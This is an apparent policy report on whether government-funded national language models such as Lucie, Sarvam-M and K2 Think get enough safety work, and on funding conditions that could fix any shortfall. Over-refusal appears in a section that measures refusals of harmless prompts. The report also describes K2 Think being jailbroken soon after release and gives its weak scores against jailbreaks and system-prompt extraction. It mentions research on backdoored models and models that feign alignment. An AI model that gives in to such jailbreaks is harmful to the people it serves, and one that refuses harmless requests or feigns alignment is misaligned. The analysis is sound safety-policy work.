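President Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, 18 days after Lucie's launch. A month-long trial would still have been running during the summit, where a government-backed French chatbot would have made a good exhibit. This timing fits the theory that political events push developers to launch too early.

The Open Source Initiative's calendar entry for another event, the *Paris Open Source AI Summit* (2025), gives its date as 22 January, the day before the launch. In *The third way of artificial intelligence*, Linagora describes itself as a founding member and sponsor of that summit. Lucie's main selling point was that its code, data and weights were all open, so an open-source conference was a natural occasion for it. The kick-off of the France 2030 project fell in the same week, and the team had only finished training the model in December.

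In the explanation quoted by the press, Linagora cited enthusiasm and data collection but neither summit. The open-source event and the kick-off explain the exact date better than Macron's larger summit does, though everyone may have become keener to have something to show as that summit approached. Nothing reported so far shows that the government asked for a January launch. The grant agreement's list of deliverables or the correspondence between Linagora and its funders could settle the question. Until someone publishes them, Lucie is weak evidence that summits cause premature launches.

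### Sarvam-M and the wrong kind of scrutiny

*Sarvam AI unveils multilingual LLM* (Mathew, 2025) reports that Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in late May 2025, after India's government had picked it as the first company to build a model under the IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam made the 24-billion-parameter model by further training Mistral Small, a French model. It's unclear whether any state money went into Sarvam-M itself, but critics still judged it as the work of a national champion, a company the government has chosen to compete with foreign developers.

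Two days after Sarvam-M's release, Deedy Das of the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures pointed out that it had only 23 downloads. Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M* reports that Das contrasted this with Dia, a model by two Korean students that had 200,000 downloads in a month. Das called the result "embarrassing" and questioned the value of such incremental work. By 30 May, *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025) described criticism of the company in light of its private funding and its role in the national programme.

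The download count was a poor measure. StartupTalky gives 334 for the same two days, about 15 times Das's figure. DeepakNess' *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* (2025) reports a total of 269,186 by 4 June, so in about two weeks Sarvam-M had passed the figure Das cited as a success. Download counts also include automated downloads and don't show how many people use a model.

Sarvam did not withdraw anything. Its co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the model an "important stepping stone" towards sovereign AI. A colleague, Aashay Sachdeva, posted evidence of it answering questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam in Hindi. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, argued that a product does not have to succeed immediately.

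Both sides argued about popularity, originality and exam questions, not about whether Sarvam-M would help a fraudster or give a Tamil speaker dangerous medical advice. Sarvam AI said the example conversations were meant to improve the model's Indian languages, coding and mathematics, and to give it a character that emphasises Indian cultural values. That character may well include refusing to insult people, but Sarvam AI listed no separate aim for handling harmful requests.

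Developers learn from this reception that building on a foreign model is embarrassing. South Korea's ministry enforces the same preference for domestic training with its originality rule. A developer who trains from scratch avoids this criticism but does not inherit the base model's refusals, and nobody in the argument over Sarvam-M was asking for proof that a developer had replaced them.

### K2 Think

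Unlike Lucie, the Emirati model K2 Think was very good at mathematics and easy to misuse. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the company G42 launched it in Abu Dhabi on 9 September 2025. MBZUAI claimed in *K2 Think delivers performance on par with the most advanced reasoning models* (2025) that the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed rivals 20 times larger. The university published the weights and opened a free website.

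Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI got K2 Think to give instructions for illegal activities that it should have refused. Business of Tech (2025) dates this to two days after the launch, while Nelson's headline, *‘K2 Think’ AI Model Jailbroken Mere Hours After Release*, puts it within hours. A quick jailbreak does not by itself show that a developer neglected safety. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, including private ones, though some took minutes and others hours.

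The developers' own results are more informative. The third version of their technical report, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), *K2-Think*, has a section on red teaming, by which they mean automated tests on 23 public safety benchmarks. They took 100 cases from each and scored the share of safe responses:

| Area | Average score | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk content | 0.83 | 0.49, on physical safety |
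| Staying safe over a long conversation | 0.89 | 0.73, on one set of sensitive dialogues |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.35, on keeping its hidden instructions secret |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | 0.37, on harmful requests hidden inside other tasks |
| Overall | 0.75 | |

K2 Think scored 0.99 on one set of openly harmful questions but 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks. The cyberattack score is based on 100 cases and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model may have been failing on 43% to 63% of such requests. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall result as a solid baseline but acknowledge that the public system needs thorough improvement against jailbreaks.

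MBZUAI built K2 Think from the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, first training it on example answers in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and general chat. It then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, all with answers that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues chose this method partly because it avoids the complexity and cost of training on human preferences. They describe no safety training stage, so much of K2 Think's ability to refuse harmful requests probably came from example answers that other models had written.

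The team put much more effort into capability than into safety. It tried more than 30 sets of standing instructions to raise scores, with almost no gain, and averaged each capability result over 16 runs. Adding a few thousand safety examples would have been a small job by comparison. Of the three launches, this is the one where more safety work would most clearly have made a difference, because the model was already capable but lacked safeguards.

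It's unclear whether the team had the safety results before it opened the website and offered businesses what it called a "production-ready" connection to the model. It either launched knowing that about half of the cyberattack requests got through or ran the tests only afterwards. Neither is a good way to release a model, but the team deserves credit for publishing such unflattering scores. SK Telecom and Upstage published no safety scores for their Korean models.

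MBZUAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Polyakov. Cheng and colleagues write that they were working on the weaknesses in the public system. Fixes there would protect visitors to the website but not change the copies people had already downloaded. K2 Think V2, a successor with 70 billion parameters, followed on 28 January 2026. In the announcement, MBZUAI (2026) stressed sovereignty, noting that the new model no longer depended on Alibaba's and that the developers had opened everything from the pretraining data onwards.

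### Launches that made no news

Lucie's developers have since released a second family of models, Luciole, without comparable trouble. The partners used the France 2030 money to build versions with 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. Hunter (2025), in *OpenLLM France*, says they used 5 trillion tokens of text, up from 3 trillion for Lucie, and filtered out toxic pages with lists of banned words and with classifiers. OpenLLM France also lists published datasets, work on speech and images, an assessment of the models' environmental impact, work with teachers on models for education, and work with experts to raise awareness of AI's risks.

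During the grant period, the developers also did the preference training they had been unable to do for Lucie. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1*, the chat version was trained on 2.6 million examples in its first stage, eight times as many as the January 2025 chatbot had in total, and later on 284,000 preference examples. The developers have also fixed the presentation problem by warning that the model generates made-up facts and telling companies to test it thoroughly before using it.

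The developers have made less visible progress on safeguards. The €10.5 million project paid for preference training, but the model card has no safety results. The training topics are mathematics, science, coding, general chat, translation and answering questions from documents. Nearly all of the post-training data was in English, so it is uncertain how well any refusals carry over to French. Hunter, who works at Linagora, explains that human annotation is expensive and that data from other language models carries their biases.

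Luciole's release may also have been quiet partly because few people used the model. People downloaded the 8-billion-parameter chat model 388 times in one month in mid-2026, and no commercial host listed on its page was running it. With so few users, a serious fault could easily go unreported.

These cases can't be used to calculate a meaningful failure rate. Dividing the three troubled launches by the 50 projects in CNAS's index gives 6%, but many of the 50 never had a public chat site, journalists tend to cover chatbot errors rather than uneventful launches, and Sarvam-M's trouble had nothing to do with safety.

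Private developers have had similar failures. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism that it stated falsehoods confidently. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Meta could have afforded more testers than Linagora. To find out whether national models fail more often, someone would have to list launches of national and private models before knowing how they turned out, and follow each for the same length of time.

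## Whether state funding is the cause

National developers differ from OpenAI and Google in much more than their source of funding. Most have smaller budgets, started later, publish their weights and serve languages with little safety data. Any of these differences could hold back safety work at a private company too, so the useful comparison is with private developers in a similar position.

### Who the ratings include

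*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These are policies that explain how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The paper used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 54%.

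The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Developer | Type | Framework score | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial, US | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Commercial, US | 33% | 2.28 |
| G42 | National champion, UAE | 24% | Not rated |
| Meta | Commercial, US | 21% | 1.32 |
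| Google DeepMind | Commercial, US | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | Commercial, US | 16% | 0.65 |
| Magic | Small commercial, US | 11% | Not rated |
| Naver | Entered South Korea's state competition | 10% | Not rated |
| Cohere | Commercial with some state investment, Canada | 8% | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Commercial, China | None published | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Commercial, China | None published | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Commercial, China | None published | 0.47 |
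| Mistral | Commercial with some state investment, France | None published | 0.33 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | State laboratory, UAE | None published | Not rated |

The table leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose frameworks scored between 16% and 18%.

G42 and Naver are the only national developers with framework scores. They average 17%, compared with 19.5% for the other ten companies, but that difference is too small to be meaningful when G42 and Naver differ from each other by 14 points. Their average is also higher than the scores of two small companies, Magic (11%) and Cohere (8%). The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, made the same promise in Seoul but published no framework. Mistral and four others also failed to publish one.

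G42's third place needs two qualifications. SaferAI, the organisation behind the ratings, helped G42 write its framework, so the document may fit SaferAI's criteria unusually well. G42 and another organisation also launched K2 Think, which gave unsafe answers to about half of the requests for help with cyberattacks in its developers' own tests, so G42's policy on catastrophic risk did not ensure ordinary safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than its framework says.

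The Index includes none of the developers of the main national models, but it shows how low the commercial standard is. The four companies in it best known for open-weight models (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.64, compared with 2.32 for the top three. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that three of the four did not answer the institute's survey, so some of their work may have gone uncredited. But the reviewers' advice to Mistral included improving its weak results on safety benchmarks (Future of Life Institute).

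### Small budgets and fixed costs

A safety test costs about the same whether the model behind it cost $5 million or $500 million. Suppose a team wants a basic round of evaluation in five languages, at these assumed prices:

- Ten native speakers attack the model for eight weeks at $2,000 a week each: $160,000.
- Two engineers spend half a year building and running automated tests, at $150,000 a year each: $150,000.
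- Four specialists in weapons and computer security work for six weeks at $5,000 a week each: $120,000.
- Translators adapt 2,000 prompts into each of the five languages at $5 a prompt: $50,000.
- Computing costs $20,000.

The total is $500,000.

| Project budget | Evaluation cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500,000 | 10% |
| $50 million | $500,000 | 1% |
| $500 million | $500,000 | 0.1% |
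| $500 million, with ten times the testing | $5 million | 1% |

The smallest budget is a little below what Taiwan gave TAIDE, and the middle one is close to the figure for SEA-LION. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the last row, the large project does ten times as much testing as the small one, but the share of its budget spent on testing is only a tenth as large. Developers also have to pay for testing again with each new version, because results for the old weights don't carry over.

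Limited resources explain quite well why small projects skip outside specialists and human red-teamers. Lucie's developers said they left out preference training for lack of time and labour. Limited resources explain much less well why a project would skip basic safety work, since even a small team can use public sets of harmful prompts and handwritten refusals like Japan's. They also don't explain why SK Telecom, which could afford a very large model, reported no safety tests of it.

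When governments decide how many teams to fund, they also affect how much of each team's budget goes to fixed costs. If one team has $50 million, the evaluation above takes 1% of its budget. If five teams split that money equally, each must pay the $500,000 out of $10 million, so testing takes 5%. The same would be true if a private investor split the money among five rival startups, but governments have an extra reason to split it because they want to be seen as fair.

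### Late entry

A developer that started years ago has had time to collect examples of attacks, hire specialists and learn from complaints. If late entry explains weak safety, young private companies should have weak safety too, and national teams should improve from one model to the next.

The first prediction is partly right. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI were all founded in 2023, and they received the Index's three failing grades. But Anthropic, founded only two years earlier, came first, and Alibaba, a much older company, got a D−. Developers also don't always improve with time, as xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between editions.

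National teams' records are mixed as well. LG's scores on its own safety test rose steeply over three models, and Lucie's developers added preference training to their next model family. But Upstage reported less about safety for its second model than for its first.

Starting late also has advantages. In 2022 BigScience had few examples to copy and no capable model to use as a grader. By 2025 the Swiss team could use one from Alibaba, and Upstage could draw on public safety data. A late start is therefore a weak explanation for K2 Think's launch in late 2025 with little refusal training.

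### Open release

Of the 50 national projects that CNAS counted, 43 have published their weights or plan to. That alone could make national models look less safe than private ones. Suppose open models score 40 on some safety test and closed models score 80, regardless of who funds them. If 86% of national models and half of private models are open, national models average 45.6 and private models average 60, even though the source of funding has no effect on the scores.

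Open-weight models tend to score worse on safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which the open-weight models came last. The incentives also differ, because a company that hosts its own model earns money from each request and can spend some of it on safeguards, while a developer earns nothing from downloaded copies.

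A developer who expects people to train the refusals away may also see little point in refusal training, but other safeguards are available. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models resisted malicious retraining ten times better when harmful material was removed from their training text than when defences were added afterwards, though the removal posed some risk to useful abilities. Only teams that train from scratch can filter the text this way, because a model adapted from someone else's has already been trained. Bengio and colleagues also report that OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before release, to see what an attacker could achieve, and that these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

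Open release therefore explains part of the gap between national developers and the closed American laboratories, but it can't explain differences among open models. Apertus has open data as well as open weights, and its team reported more safety work than any of the Korean teams.

### Scarce people and data

Some languages lack both testers and test data, as the SEA-LION team found with Lao and Khmer. If this shortage were the main cause of weak safety, national models would be weakest in small languages, and private models would be weak in them too.

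Meta's Llama does show this pattern in small languages, as do Apertus and one of LG's models. But Korean models refuse direct harmful requests at least as well in Korean as in English, so a shortage of Korean data doesn't explain the differences between the Korean teams. A lack of Arabic testers also can't explain K2 Think's poor results on widely used public benchmarks.

### What remains for the funder

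These four explanations leave little evidence that public money itself reduces safety work. The publicly funded Apertus team reported the most safety work, and SK Telecom, which relied little on state processors, reported the least. If public money were the cause, the developers with the most state support should do the least safety work.

In a rough before-and-after comparison, LG's safety scores were poor before the state competition and much better during it. The whole field improved over the same period, so little of LG's improvement can be attributed to the competition, but there is no sign that joining it made LG careless.

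The terms governments attach to funding are a more plausible cause of any underinvestment in safety than the funding itself. Governments decide whether a team has money for testers, how many teams share the funding, and how many points safety is worth when teams are scored. Korea's scorecard gave weak incentives for safety, and India's grant terms didn't mention refusals. Measuring the effect of such terms would require comparing similar teams under different terms, or one team before and after its terms changed. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

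### The case for spending little

A small safety budget may also be appropriate if a model adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as how much its release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. A criminal who can download a model as large as Kimi K3 has no reason to use a university's 8-billion-parameter model to plan an attack.

If people who mean harm pick the best tool available, what a new model adds for a given task is

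added ability = max(0, new model's ability − ability of the best model already available)

If the best open model scores 70 on a dangerous chemistry task and the national model scores 40, the national model adds no capability that isn't already available. Even a perfect safeguard on it would therefore prevent almost no harm. The Swiss team's weapons tests of Apertus fit this reasoning.

Still, the calculation has to be done task by task. A government usually funds a national model because foreign ones are poor at something, such as the country's language. Suppose the best foreign open model scores 50 at writing a convincing scam in Lao and the national model scores 65. The national model then adds 15 points because it writes better Lao, which is what the government paid for. So the argument holds for nerve agents but not for fraud, harassment or propaganda in the national language.

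The argument also applies only to people who set out to do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain doesn't look for the strongest model first, so a stronger model elsewhere doesn't help them. They may also trust a model more because the government paid for it.

Public services add to this reliance. Lu and colleagues observe that officials increasingly trust the output of language models when making decisions. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to bring AI into public administration. The terms provide for European data centres and a supervisory board of European nationals, which protect state control of the system but don't make its answers safer. Mistral then came last in the Index. Lu and colleagues also describe a Singaporean skills agency that runs 30,000 customer cases a quarter through a language model. If such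 a system misread 1% of them, it would get 300 cases wrong each quarter.

Once released, a model's weights cannot be recalled. Websites can remove the model, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that many small increases in risk can build up. If each of the 50 projects in the CNAS index raised total risk by 1%, the compounded increase would be 64%. That figure is probably far too pessimistic for weapons risk, since most of these models add nothing to it, but less so for scams in 50 countries' languages.

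The models are improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Upstage's second model was far better at repairing software than its first, and Korea is planning a frontier project to match China's best open models. A team that hires safety staff only once its model is dangerous will probably release the model before those staff are ready.

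Developers can therefore reasonably spend little on preventing weapons misuse of a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download. They still need to spend more than a little on making everyday advice safe, on preventing abuse in the national language, and on the safety of any model that will answer the public on a ministry's behalf.

### What the law requires

The European Union and South Korea both base safety duties on the total amount of computing used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

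The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains two levels of duty under the EU's AI Act. The lower level applies to general-purpose models, which normally include any model that generates language and was trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. None of these duties requires a provider to test whether its model is safe.

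The EU AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated in July 2026, keeps this threshold and also lets the Commission designate models trained with less compute. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that month, mainly changed deadlines and supervisors' powers, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

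Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Lucie, have until August 2027 to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry's draft decree set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare for safety incidents. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content and extra precautions for "high-impact" uses. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won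 (about $20,000), one twenty-fifth of what the evaluation in the earlier example would cost.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. A good estimate is therefore

FLOP = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. SK Telecom's technical report puts A.X K1's training data at about 10 trillion tokens. The model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token.

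| Model | Estimated FLOP | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of Korea's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% | 2% |

All four models pass the EU's lower threshold, and none reaches the upper one. Counting all 519 billion parameters would put A.X K1 above the upper threshold, at 3.1 × 10^25 operations, but the model uses only some of them at a time. Its total also comes out below the upper threshold when estimated from its hardware. If all 1,536 processors had sustained 10^15 operations a second, more than such chips usually manage in training, they would have done 9.7 × 10^24 operations in 73 days.

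The larger Apertus model is not far below the EU's threshold. Another 8.8 trillion tokens of training would take it over, because further training of the same model counts towards the total. The EU's rules cover the Swiss team because people in the EU can download its model. If the licence counts as free and open, the team's main duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. EU law did not require the red teaming that Apertus went through, and Korean law did not require the testing that SK Telecom didn't report, because its model is below Korea's threshold.

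Teams that adapt an existing model have even fewer duties. In the EU, they become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. SEA-LION's 70-billion-parameter version took about an eightieth as much computing as Apertus, so it would fall far below that threshold. Yet such training can weaken the refusals a model came with, so a team can damage a base model's safeguards without taking on any of the original developer's duties.

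The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a legal rule on safety budgets. Signatories that have a model with systemic risk must give the people managing that risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). On these estimates, this requirement would not bind the developers of Apertus or A.X K1.

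Governments may also weaken the rules to help the companies they support. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on local firms. State backing could thus reduce safety work in a way that would not appear in any grant. The two governments did have a technical case, since Yoshua Bengio and other experts also wanted the threshold revised. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to revising it, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

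### An answer for each yardstick

National developers as a group do not clearly underinvest in safety compared with private developers of similar models. The two groups' framework scores and attack success rates overlap, and the commercial open-weight companies in the Index set a low standard. Some national developers do fall short of good private practice, notably K2 Think's developers and, judging by its technical report, SK Telecom. The Swiss team did more safety work than many companies.

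Most national projects don't publish the figures needed to work out what share of their budgets goes to safety. Safety receives a very small share of India's and Korea's wider AI budgets, but that is weak evidence of neglect, because those budgets also cover thousands of processors, which lowers safety's share of the total.

Whether investment in safety is adequate for the risk depends on the type of harm. Small models such as Apertus probably have enough protection against weapons misuse, mainly because they can't help much with weapons. Protection for ordinary users looks inadequate in several cases, particularly in smaller languages and in models meant for schools or public offices. The clearest shortfall is in capable models with open weights, such as Solar Open 2, for which Upstage published no misuse tests.

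## Funding conditions that could correct a shortfall

If the terms of funding discourage safety work more than public money itself does, a government can change those terms and keep funding models. Funders already set detailed conditions on matters from licences to pay rises, but few of their current funding calls contain a safety condition that a careless team would fail to meet.

### What current calls require

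In 2024 the European Union offered €25 million for an open model covering all its official languages. This appears to be the call behind OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities and companies. The European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists seven measures of success, the last of which is "Validation of the safety of the deployable model, through appropriate testing procedures". It sets no pass mark and names no tester, so a team could satisfy this measure with a test of its own design. The Commission also holds an ethics review before it releases the money, but the reviewers have only a proposal to judge at that point.

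OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* gives 31 January 2028 as the due date for both the final models and the evaluation report. The report may well cover safety, which is among the evaluation goals in OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. But if both are delivered on the same day, the report's findings can't delay the models.

The EU's newer Frontier AI Grand Challenge is much more ambitious. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year to train a model that outperforms the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The conditions include at least 400 billion parameters and "Full alignment with the EU AI Act", according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led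 by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

The amount of safety work the legal condition requires depends on whether training passes 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for adversarial testing. If EUROPA trains on 15 trillion tokens and uses all 400 billion parameters for each one, training takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. But the organisers want modular designs, which use only some of their parameters at a time. If the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, training on the same number of tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. It would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters per token. EUROPA could therefore comply with the Act without any adversarial testing, unless the Commission designates the model or the grant agreement asks for more.

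SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs a competition that gives ten teams €3 million each for seven months, then six teams €8 million each for another eight months. The first-stage milestones include technical results, new partnerships and controls on computing costs, but nothing on safety, though the final contracts may differ. SPRIND announced the ten teams in July (SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026)).

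Japan's 2026 GENIAC call offers about ¥10 billion (roughly $65 million). NEDO, the agency that runs the programme, sets out the selection criteria in *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). They include ambitious benchmark targets, novelty and market size. A company earns extra points for trying its model out with customers, for doing so abroad, and for promising to raise wages. It earns no extra points for safety, though a separate research plan from the economy ministry could add requirements. IndiaAI's call included "ethical AI guidelines" but also did not mention refusals or red teaming.

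Two calls from the EU's research programme are more specific. The European Commission's *Advancing Large AI Models* gives "red teaming for safety and security" as an example of suitable testing. The Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, a topic for 2027, combines training a frontier model with research on making such models cheaper to run and safer. The topic description suggests work on jailbreaks, backdoors and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, but it does not reserve money for this work or require a test before release.

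### A reserved share of the budget

A funder could set a minimum for safety spending in the grant agreement. The team would list testers, annotators and safety training under one heading, and the funder's auditors would check the spending. The Commission already limits some parts of a budget. In the research call that mentions red teaming, teams may spend up to 10% of the budget on collecting data and up to 10% on computing for small experiments. Auditors can enforce a minimum for safety in the same way they enforce these limits.

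A flat percentage would work badly, because a basic evaluation costs about the same for any model. At the $500,000 assumed earlier, a 5% reserve would give a $5 million project half of what it needs and a $500 million project fifty times as much. A better rule is

reserve = the larger of $500,000 and 1% of the budget

This gives $500,000 to projects of $5 million and $50 million, and $5 million to a project of $500 million. For the smallest projects, the funder should add the money to the grant, since taking it from the existing budget would use a tenth of that budget. The loss would have little effect on large projects. For example, one percent of the 73 days SK Telecom spent on pretraining is about 18 hours.

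The rules on eligible costs matter as much as the amount of funding. Under the GENIAC call, a large company can claim only computing and outside help with preparing data, so it couldn't use the grant to pay its own red-teamers. Smaller companies can claim outsourced work more generally. A reserve that covers only processors would not fix the Lucie team's shortage of people.

Teams could get around a safety reserve by relabelling other work as safety work. The same engineers often teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse, and an auditor can't easily tell how many of their hours went to safety. A team that is short of computing power will also want to spend the reserve on processors. OpenEuroLLM (2026) quotes Jan Hajič of Charles University as saying that the project still faced significant challenges in securing enough computing power for its final models. A reserve is therefore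 most useful when a team wants to do safety work but lacks the money for staff, and it does little to change the priorities of a team that wants to win a contest.

### Weights and gates

State funding competitions need conditions on safety results. Developers may welcome them. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) records the views of a task force of companies including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft, whose members said that spending on safety is hard to justify inside a company because success means that nothing happens. Points for safety in a state competition would give a safety team something to show its managers.

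A funder can give safety more weight in the total score, or it can require every model to meet a minimum safety standard. Suppose three teams compete, and the ministry marks each model out of 100 for capability and, separately, for safety. The last four columns show each model's total score under different safety weights.

| Team | Capability | Safety | 5% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
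| A | 90 | 30 | 87.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 81.0 |

Team A's model is strong and unsafe, and it wins even when safety makes up a fifth of the score. For B to overtake A, the weight of safety has to exceed

A's capability lead / (A's capability lead + B's safety lead) = 15 / (15 + 50) = 23%

If A raises its capability to 100 without improving safety, the necessary weight rises to 25 / (25 + 50), or 33%. So the more capable the unsafe model is, the more easily it wins, which is the opposite of what the public needs. But a weight above 60% would be too high, because the ministry would then pick team C, whose model is the least capable and only slightly safer than B's.

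Suppose the ministry requires a safety score of at least 70. Team A is excluded however capable its model becomes, and B beats C on capability. But this gate gives B no reason to stay at 80 when 70 is enough. A ministry could combine a gate that excludes models it considers unacceptable with a safety weight of perhaps 10% or 20% to reward teams that exceed the minimum.

South Korea's ministry excluded Naver Cloud over originality despite its top-four score, which shows that a funder can enforce a requirement against a powerful company. GENIAC requires companies to guard against technology leaks. Companies submit a checklist of their precautions, NEDO can attach conditions or demand corrections later, and a company that ignores such a demand can in effect lose its grant. A safety requirement could follow the same sequence, giving companies a few weeks to fix a failing model before the funder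 withdraws support.

For a funder, choosing a pass mark is harder than choosing a safety testing procedure. Japan AISI has published a free testing tool with 258 questions for a model and 92 checklist items for the people running it. The institute set no pass mark because the level of safety a system needs depends on its use. A funder would have to set one for each kind of project.

It would also need a large enough test. Suppose a model gives safe answers 75% of the time and the gate is set at 70%. With 50 independent prompts, the model would fail by chance about one time in six. With 200, it would fail less than 5% of the time. The extra prompts are well worth their cost when a company may lose a year of processors over the result.

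### Excessive refusals and censorship

A model that refuses everything would meet a funding condition based only on harmful requests, so the funder can also limit how often the model refuses harmless ones. Solar Open refused 19% of borderline harmless prompts. It would have met a limit of 25%, but Upstage would have had to reduce its refusals to meet a limit of 10%.

A 2024 Chinese technical standard for public chatbots sets limits on both too few and too many refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard also shows how a government can use a safety requirement for censorship, because its list of content to block starts with violations of "core socialist values".

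Democratic governments could abuse a gate more subtly, for instance by treating questions about a territorial dispute or a minister's record as "sensitive". Funders can make this harder by publishing the categories of harm, even if they keep the questions secret. They can also include lawful criticism of the government in the set of harmless requests, so that a model loses marks if it declines to discuss a corruption case. This only works if somebody outside the ministry chooses the questions, and it offers no protection from a government that also controls the tester.

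### Independent testing before release

Under this condition, the developer gives a testing body a copy of the finished model before anyone else can use it. The testers spend several weeks attacking it, the developer fixes the problems they find, and the testers check the fixes. The developer can publish the model after those checks.

The Commission has already used this sequence outside language models. Another topic in its 2024 call funds a new way of scanning patients and requires teams to complete a pre-clinical phase before testing it in a clinical environment. For OpenEuroLLM, moving the evaluation report three months ahead of the final models would achieve something similar at almost no cost.

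Shorter projects have less time for testing. GENIAC normally supports a model for six months, and a six-week test would take nearly a quarter of that. Teams would cut the test short unless the funder extended the schedule or let testers start on earlier versions.

Cost is the other obstacle, especially for small teams. Giving each of India's 20 chosen models the $500,000 evaluation would cost $10 million, more than four times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission's whole safety pillar. Small developers could not pay their share, so a rule that made them pay would select developers by wealth rather than safety. GENIAC already covers two-thirds of eligible costs for smaller firms and half for large ones. A funder could cover a similar share of testing costs, or all of them, and require less testing for models that add little risk.

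### What hidden tests can solve

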